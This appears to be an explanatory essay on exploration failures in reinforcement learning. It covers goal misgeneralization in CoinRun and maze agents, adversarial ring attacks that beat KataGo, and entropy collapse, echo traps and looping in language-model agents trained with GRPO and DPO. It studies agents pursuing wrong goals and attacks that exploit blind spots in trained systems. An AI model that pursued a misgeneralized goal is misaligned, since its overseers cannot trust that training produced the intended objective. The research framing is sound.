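Exploration matters again once the designer moves the coin in some training levels, because the agent has to reach the coin there to learn that it gives the reward. An agent that only runs right will reach it by accident in about half of the levels. In a maze, the reward could lie down a side passage that an agent with a fixed route never enters. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agents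 kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun can't be assumed to work in other games.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that such a failure can survive training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. If training only guarantees an average return within ε of the best possible, this agent meets that standard whenever α is no larger than ε. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, it would lose at most 0.02 on average in training, but it could lose more than 0.9 in use if every level there called for different behaviour under the two goals. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough to prevent much of the failure.

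The proposed remedy is to have an algorithm choose the training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the algorithm keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer earns a good return. If the agent's worst shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best under any mix of the available levels. In experiments with small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the wrong goal. The new method made this less common but did not eliminate it. The algorithm explores levels rather than actions. It can find only levels that the designer's generator can produce, and it needs correct rewards in them.

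### What the network adds

When the training data are consistent with two goals, the network and the training method determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour. The training mazes contained neither gems nor red lines, so exploring them more thoroughly could not have shown the agent whether colour or shape mattered.

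jbkjr and Langosco suggest that "go right" wins in CoinRun because it requires such simple actions. The commenter on their post objected that getting to the corner of a maze is a good deal more complicated than running right, although the agents preferred the corner to the cheese too. The corner might still be easier to learn than the cheese, so the objection doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that "simple" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can use it to predict which goal an agent will learn.

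PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates future reward, and a further experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the two can learn different things from the same experience. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent on through the wall in all 114 cases.

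Poor exploration therefore explains almost none of the failure in CoinRun. The designer's levels were consistent with more than one goal, and the network and training method led the agent to learn the wrong one.

### Rings on the Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. CoinRun's training levels restricted where the coin could appear, but self-play can reach any legal Go position, so the positions KataGo trained on depended largely on its own moves.

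Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own, and then captures the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

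Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had learned a wrong goal, KataGo was still playing to win these games, but it badly misjudged one kind of position.

More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's search uses the network to suggest moves and judge the resulting positions. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. So the search probably detects the danger only when it reaches the capture itself. With three plausible moves per turn and a capture 15 moves away, there would be 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, sequences to check. Going from 4,096 positions to ten million would let the program look only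 about seven moves further ahead. KataGo's real search is more selective, but it faces the same difficulty.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version that examined just 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against these newer versions, it won again with slightly different rings.

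In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

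| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

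All these attacks use rings, but the attackers differ, so the rows don't measure progress on a single scale. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker that tricked it into giving away two stones for nothing won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096. The latest KataGo version tested was from May 2024, and later versions may do better.

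The vision transformer also failed on rings, so the old network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. A program whose only opponent matches it in strength and style of play gains little from trying unusual strategies, and it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. This would be premature convergence, caused by too little variety among opponents. The attackers' success fits this explanation, because Wang and colleagues started theirs from a random network partly to make it explore unusual play.

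But too little exploration can't explain why the defences failed, because they gave KataGo many examples of rings. In the nine rounds, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker. It learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, yet lost to new ones whose rings had a different size or different stones inside, variations that hardly matter to a human player. So too little exploration probably contributed to the original weakness, but the weakness persisted more because the network learns narrowly from examples. Both research teams propose training against a varied population of opponents. If a program trained this way discovered the ring attack and learned a defence that also worked against new rings, the case against self-play would be much stronger.

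### What an evaluator would see

A simple program can detect a loop by counting repeated positions. It is harder to tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because both kinds of agent behave almost identically while the coin stays at the end. Testing them on thousands of new levels from the same generator would not distinguish them. The evaluator has to think of moving the coin, and then compare how often the agent collects it with how often an agent would do so by accident.

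Once the coin has moved, an agent pursuing the wrong goal can get stuck in a loop. In one example in *CoinRun*, the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. In training, the coin was always at that wall and ended the level, so the agent had never reached the wall without the level ending. An evaluator who saw only this scene might recommend more random actions, which could raise the agent's score without changing its goal.

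Another game in Langosco and colleagues' experiments rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent gathered far more keys than it needed when keys were plentiful. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

An agent's own uncertainty may not give a warning either. KataGo was most confident while walking into the trap. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it seemed unsure. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, apparently because the network did not represent the coin at all.

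Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker did. An automated attacker can also miss a weakness. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of KataGo seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did badly. But the last attacker beat all the versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three versions were no stronger than the final one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

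## Experiments on training language models by reinforcement

KataGo learned from positions that its own play produced. A language model in reinforcement learning likewise learns from answers it writes itself, so a solution it never writes can't earn a reward. But before this training starts, the model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and this "base model" can often solve a hard problem once in many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement then teaches the model new solutions or only makes it more likely to write the solutions it already tends to produce.

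### How a group of answers becomes an update

Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each a reward R, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

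A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. GRPO limits the size of each update, as PPO does, but uses the group's mean reward instead of a critic.

If one answer in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the model's update.

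For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and the model learns nothing from those groups. Groups of 32 would still contain no right answer 72% of the time. The model learns just as little from problems it solves 99% of the time, because most groups then contain only right answers. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group in 100 is all right or all wrong. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns quickly from problems of medium difficulty and slowly from problems at the edge of its ability, where exploration matters most.

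Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *DeLoop*, where they trained an agent to solve coding problems by calling software tools. When they rewarded it only if its next action exactly matched a known correct one, 2.7% of groups contained any difference in reward. Partial credit raised the share to 5.3%, and also making the samples more varied raised it to 20.5%. The added variety changed the exploration but not the reward, and it increased the share more than partial credit had.

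### Why policy entropy falls

A model can learn from a group of answers only if they differ, but training tends to make them more alike. Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve in which a model's score rises as its policy entropy falls. According to *PEAR* (2025), they also traced the fall in entropy to updates that reinforce answers with both a high probability and a high advantage.

For example, suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods and uses the better one 90% of the time. The entropy of this choice is 0.33, and reinforcing the better method until the model uses it 99% of the time cuts the entropy to 0.06. If the model instead uses the better method only 1% of the time, reinforcing it up to 10% raises the entropy from 0.06 to 0.33. But a group of eight attempts contains the rare method only about 8% of the time, so most updates lower the entropy.

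Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since the model comes to put more probability on correct answers. It becomes a problem when the model puts high probability on wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on problems like those in training than on other problems, and that more severe collapse was correlated with worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. This correlation does not show that the fall in entropy caused the overconfidence.

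*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy within an answer was higher at words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that the model tended to check itself or correct a mistake where entropy was high. The proposed remedy adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, so that updates put more weight on uncertain points. Unlike the usual entropy bonus, this term does not directly push the policy towards randomness, because the algorithm treats it as a constant when computing the update.

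### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

A model that concentrates on the approach it uses most may solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer in a hundred attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, while values of k in the hundreds measure how many problems the model can solve at all within a realistic amount of sampling.

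Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would have risen from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 would have dropped from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On another test, a trained model led its base model by almost 30 points at k = 1, but the base model overtook it as k grew.

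Lucky guesses could produce such a result, since a model that writes hundreds of answers may hit the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25 and reasoned soundly at least once on 23. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

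They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model would write. On a difficult competition test, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but that check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

To find out why the range narrowed, they changed one setting at a time:

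- **More answers per problem.** Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still won at large k. This comes close to varying exploration alone, although it also gives the model four times as many answers to learn from.
- **A higher temperature after training.** They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little and did not close the gap, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing.
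- **A penalty for moving away from the base model.** This might seem a good way to preserve variety, but it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Changing the algorithm made little difference either. Across six algorithms, accuracy after training stayed roughly 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve. This fits the view that a model has trouble getting past its habits when it learns from experience it generates itself.

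The trained models meet part of the test for premature convergence, because better answers to some problems existed and the models had almost stopped trying them. But the models had improved on the measure that training maximizes, and a user who asks a question once is better off with the trained model. The lost variety matters more to an agent that fails and has to try again, since its second attempt is likely to resemble its first.

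How much "sharpening" can achieve is also debatable. If a base model finds a proof once in 100 attempts and the trained model finds it half the time, pass@1,024 hardly changes, yet many people would call this a new ability. The argument is stronger for long tasks. A model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely to detect with pass@k at any practical value of k. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Better reliability at familiar steps can therefore produce a result the base model would almost never reach.

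*ProRL* (2025) disputes the finding more directly and holds that much longer training adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to go beyond the base model, using a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty. This could work because of how GRPO learns from groups of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1% to 25%, the share of groups that provide a learning signal rises from 8% to 90%. Neither approach isolates the effect of exploration, though, because both also change what the model practises. The results of Yue and colleagues are best read as applying to the training methods and model sizes they tested, not as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

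### The echo trap

An agent that acts over several turns has more ways to narrow its experience, because its early actions affect what it sees later. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on four tasks. One was a single-turn bandit whose arms had names like "Teacher" and "Engineer". The other three took several turns: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes that can't be pulled back; Frozen Lake, where the player slides unpredictably on ice; and a simulated web shop.

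In the bandit and Sokoban tasks, agents trained with either PPO or GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, an agent in the bandit task gave varied reasons for choosing an arm, but later it wrote the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. The agent learns from its own text, so when some wording earns a reward, the agent repeats it until it has little else to learn from. Training did not collapse with either algorithm in the web shop, where the model did well from the start.

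Variation in reward was an early warning sign. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward collapsed only around step 90. In the bandit, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average kept rising until step 120. Someone watching only the average would have thought training was going well. Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily during successful learning, and sudden rises often accompanied collapse, so low entropy was not by itself a sign of trouble.

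Shrinking variation could do damage through GRPO's formula, which can turn trivial differences in reward into large updates once an agent's attempts are nearly alike. These agents lost 0.1 points for a badly formatted response. If 15 of 16 attempts earn the same reward and the last earns 0.1 less for its format, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −3.9. An attempt that failed the whole task while the other 15 succeeded would get the same advantage.

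Wang and colleagues first tried to prevent collapse by training only on the starting situations where rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the situations delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. This test changed only one setting, but the filter selected among experiences the agent already had and did not make it try anything new. The full remedy, StarPO-S, combines the filter with a critic and looser limits on updates. It did better in all the tasks, but because it changes several things at once, its success doesn't show how much of the problem was poor exploration.

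In another of their experiments, they trained agents on Sokoban with a fixed number of attempts per update, divided among more or fewer starting positions. Success on Sokoban itself was nearly the same at every setting, between 19.5% and 21.1%. On Frozen Lake, which the agents had not practised, success was 21.5% with four attempts per position but 12.5% with two or one. Using more than four attempts per position also did slightly worse. More varied starting positions helped in the new game only as long as the agent could compare several attempts at the same position, as GRPO requires. However, the experiment varied the range of situations the designer supplied, not how the agent explored them.

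The agents also wrote less reasoning as training went on. In Sokoban, it fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Since the reward depended mainly on the result, a lucky success reinforced whatever the agent had written before it. Wang and colleagues found incoherent reasoning that had earned high rewards.

### Instability that averages hide

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a problem that the usual warning signs may not reveal. When an agent calls a tool, such as a search engine, the tool's reply can put the agent in a situation that it would rarely have produced by writing text. The agent reaches this unfamiliar situation without exploring in the usual sense, and training may have prepared it poorly for what comes next.

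Many algorithms weight updates by the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability under an earlier reference policy. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a ratio of 1.02, while raising it by the same amount from 0.001 to 0.011 gives a ratio of 11. The noise in the updates grows with the square of this ratio, so a few unlikely actions can cause most of it.

In small experiments with an open model, Microsoft tracked the largest 5% of these changes separately for ordinary text and for text after a tool call. They grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or shrank in ordinary text. The overall averages of loss, reward and entropy showed no corresponding jump. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which is good evidence that the tools' output contributed to it.

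The experiments were short and designed for clear illustration rather than for statistical power. They measured the stability of updates, not whether the finished agent failed or looped more often. This work therefore makes it plausible that training can go wrong unnoticed in rare situations, but it doesn't connect this to failures in use.

### When the reward depends on exploring

Unlike most of the tasks so far, a bandit requires an agent to gather information before it can score well. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined language models in bandits and tic-tac-toe and found three weaknesses. The models were greedy, favoured frequent actions, and often failed to act on what they knew, a failure the researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

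Schmied and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on reasoning the models had written themselves, the models explored more and acted on their knowledge more often. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found was on mathematics problems, which reward the right answer. In a bandit problem, a model can also increase its reward by finding out which options are better. Ghosh and colleagues' guessing agent never learned to try a second label because it never needed one in training. Reinforcement may therefore remove or strengthen exploration, depending on whether the reward requires it. Schmied and colleagues also added standard exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy during training, but exploration alone can't explain the overall improvement from training, since training also teaches the models how the tasks work.

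*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in larger text-based worlds: a household called ALFWorld, a science laboratory and a crafting game. It first measured how well an agent explored without a task. For each world, a program listed the places, objects and possible actions to discover, and the score was the share that the agent found within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, found 28.5% on average. After GRPO training on tasks, it found 18.8%. In one room, the task-trained agent looked around once and declared that it was done.

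Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, did not show this weakness and found 89.5% without any of this training. Results from small open models may therefore be a poor guide to the largest ones.

Ye and colleagues then mixed two kinds of episode in training. In most, the agent had a task and earned a reward for completing it. In the others, it had no task, and its reward was the share of discoveries it made. Both used GRPO with groups of eight. They varied only the mixture for Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, with the same training budget and settings throughout:

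| Task episodes to exploration episodes | Success when starting the task at once | Success after a period of exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 to 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 to 1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |

At the best mixture, the agent practised tasks less than the agent in the last row and still completed more of them. This is among the clearest evidence that exploration in training can help a language-model agent. But the exploration episodes also added a new reward, computed by a program with access to the world's internal state. Part of that reward was for carrying out valid actions, so the agent may have benefited from extra training on which commands work. A control that gave the agent the same information without exploration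 would separate the effect of exploring from the effect of that information.

Mixed training also reduced repetition. In failed runs, repeated actions made up 63.4% of the total for the agent trained only on tasks and 24.9% for the agent with mixed training. Loops fell from 16.0% to 7.7%, and recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. In one failed run, the task-trained agent tried to cool a mug with a fridge while standing somewhere else. The agent was told that nothing happened, but it gave the same command until its 100 steps ran out. It did so despite having a record of its failed attempts, which the robot at the locked door lacked.

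To test how the agents handled change, Ye and colleagues made three altered versions of ALFWorld, each with 274 tasks. One moved the objects to different places. Another changed what an agent had to do before using them, for instance by closing a container that was normally open. The last added distracting objects, such as several books when the task called for a particular one. The agent trained only on tasks did substantially worse in these versions. The performance of the agent with mixed training fell less, and it fell least when the agent could explore before starting the task.

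This is close to the test the question requires, because the researchers trained comparable agents with and without exploration and then changed the situation. However, the agents had not done equally well in the original world, so their scores in the altered worlds partly reflect better learning in general. The smaller drop in score is stronger evidence than the scores themselves. The best result also depended on letting the agent explore freely before the task, which may be impractical in a large or risky environment. Exploring too briefly can even do harm. When Ye and colleagues gave an untrained agent notes from only ten steps of exploration, it did worse than with no notes.

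### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop targets repetition directly instead of rewarding discovery. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments and result. Their agents worked on CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that require many calls, and summarized their history when it grew too long. Before the extra training, an agent based on Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of tasks.

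The method turns each loop into a lesson in four steps:

1. The agent works through training tasks, and a program marks every call that repeats an earlier one and returns nothing new.
2. The program takes the repeated call as the rejected action, y⁻.
3. It searches the rest of the same run for the first different action that is not a repeat, and takes this as the preferred action, y⁺.
4. Training makes the model favour y⁺ over y⁻, given the history x just before the repeated call.

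For the last step, they use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimizes

L = −ln σ( β·ln[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·ln[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the repeated one. Nobody has to supply the right answer or even say whether the run succeeded, and in fact 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

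After this training, the 8-billion-parameter agent looped in 6.1% of tasks and took 4.67 steps per task, down from 15. But its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. A test at 250 points where agents had looped suggests this is because much of what the agent learned was to stop. It repeated the old call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, and declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It chose the recorded way out about as often as before.

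Shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement, because useless repeats also fell as a share of all steps, from 24.9% to 2.5%. Still, a low loop rate can be misleading. With a higher learning rate, the agent looped in only 0.7% of tasks, but it gave up after 1.6 steps on average and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

Larger models gained more. With 32 billion parameters, the share of tasks with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Training the same model only on CodeGym also raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 33.6% to 42.5%, although it still looped in more than half of its runs there. A version of the smaller model trained on pairs from several environments looped less in the science laboratory and in a simulation of everyday apps, but completed slightly fewer tasks in both.

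Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training on the same loops. Imitating only the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%, so most of DeLoop's improvement came from contrasting those actions with the repeated one. A version using GRPO that penalized each repeat lowered the rate to 15.0%. These comparisons varied the training objective but not how widely the agent explored while it was first learning, so they can't show whether poor exploration had caused the loops. DeLoop also depends on the agent escaping loops on its own. If an agent repeats a call until the run ends, there is no later action to prefer, so the most persistent loops supply no training pairs.

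## Measurements of repetition in finished language-model agents

DeLoop's 8-billion-parameter agent looped in more than half of its tasks before it trained on its own loops. Other finished models loop anywhere from almost never to most of the time. The rate depends on the model, the temperature, the task and what the researchers count as a loop.

### Reasoning models that repeat their own text

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser rule, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, raised one model's rate from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless, such as a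 solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

At temperature zero, every model looped:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on text by DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on text by DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on text by DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, trained on text by DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B, trained on text by QwQ-32B | 30% |
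| OpenThinker3 7B, trained on text by QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in what the student learned. The comparison doesn't show what caused these errors. The student has about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, so it may be too small to represent everything the teacher does, or its training may have failed to find a good solution.

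Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The same OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses on the 20 hardest problems, compared with 13% on the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it, which can happen only after a model has solved the problem.

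The Phi-4 models also provide a small test of how reinforcement learning affects looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a little reinforcement learning added, and the two looped about equally often. The ordinary Phi-4 model, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, hardly looped. Reasoning text contains many restatements and fresh starts, so a model that learns from it also learns to restate and start over, which it can do repeatedly.

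Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at high temperatures. Most developers recommend running these models at a temperature high enough to avoid loops, so people who follow that advice should see far fewer loops than the table shows.

### When the next step is hard and repetition is easy

In one contest problem, twelve letters are randomly paired to form six words, each with its two letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The small OpenThinker3 model, the student, counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept repeating, until it ran out of space, that a word is its two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues restarted both the student and its teacher from the point where this final loop began. At temperature zero, the student looped again in all five attempts and the teacher in none.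 At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful new insight in 1 of the student's 50 continuations and in 34 of the teacher's.

Pipis and colleagues explain this as a kind of risk aversion. Restating a fact is easier to learn than taking the next step of a solution, because a fact can be restated almost anywhere, while the right next step differs from problem to problem. Their Proposition 3.1 shows how this difference in difficulty can reverse the teacher's preferences.

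Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and the same easy action with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Training minimizes

L = −p·ln q₀ − (1 − p)·(1/n)·Σ ln qᵢ

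subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct action 70% of the time. The student assigns a probability of 0.3 to the easy action and 0.14 to each of the five others, for a loss of about 1.74. If it instead assigned 0.5 to one of the five and 0.05 to each of the other four, its loss would rise to 2.14, so training pushes it to spread the probability evenly among them. At temperature zero, the teacher always makes progress and the student always takes the easy action, even though the student has learned exactly how often the teacher takes it. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, the student keeps repeating it forever. The same would happen if the student confused only three actions, since each would have a probability of about 0.23 (0.7/3), which is still below 0.3.

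A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop sooner, but doesn't make it more likely to choose the correct action when it leaves. At a temperature of 0.2, this student takes the easy action 90% of the time, so it goes round the loop nine times on average before leaving. At a temperature of 1, it takes the easy action 30% of the time and usually leaves at once. At either temperature, it chooses the correct action only one in five times that it leaves.

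Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small network trained from scratch to navigate a graph. A path led from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and otherwise jumped back to the start. At temperature zero, the trained network often bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. When shorter branches made the right choice easier to learn, the loops almost vanished.

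In another version, the training examples sometimes included wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the trained network reached the goal in 72% of tests but took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models wrote longer answers than their teacher even at temperatures where they rarely looped.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while it is working towards a solution. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the small OpenThinker3 model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

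Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph by training the network on examples of searches that picked a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. No branch was better than another in these examples, so the network only had to learn to give each one a probability of 0.2. Its probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted, so the same branch was the most probable on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature zero, the network always picks the most probable branch, even if its probability is 0.21 and the other four are just under 0.20. The network therefore kept going back to branches it had already searched, and reached the goal in 44% of tests.

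Raising the temperature almost completely fixed the problem here because the errors were so small. The network reached the goal in about 99% of tests, and at a temperature of 1 it took no more steps than a perfect learner.

Changing the training examples also worked. Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of each branch by 0.1 once it had been tried in an example, which made untried branches more likely. At temperature zero, the new network never searched a branch twice and always reached the goal. This is good evidence that a model can learn systematic exploration from examples of it. But the network learned by imitation rather than from its own trial and error, and five branches are far fewer than the possible next steps in a mathematical argument.

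### Loops of actions

An agent can keep returning its environment to the same states without repeating any text word for word. *TIDE* (2026) therefore measures loops by the environment's states. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to an earlier state or takes an action that changes nothing. If it immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeated actions count as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to loops. For example, an agent that opens and closes a drawer five times and does nothing else has a loop ratio of 80%, because the first opening and closing don't count.

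The study covers 17 models in five environments. These are the loop ratios, in percent, for six of the models:

| Model | Sudoku | Web shop | Stacking blocks | ALFWorld | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 10.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.5 | 36.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 34.3 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.2 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 37.7 |
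| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

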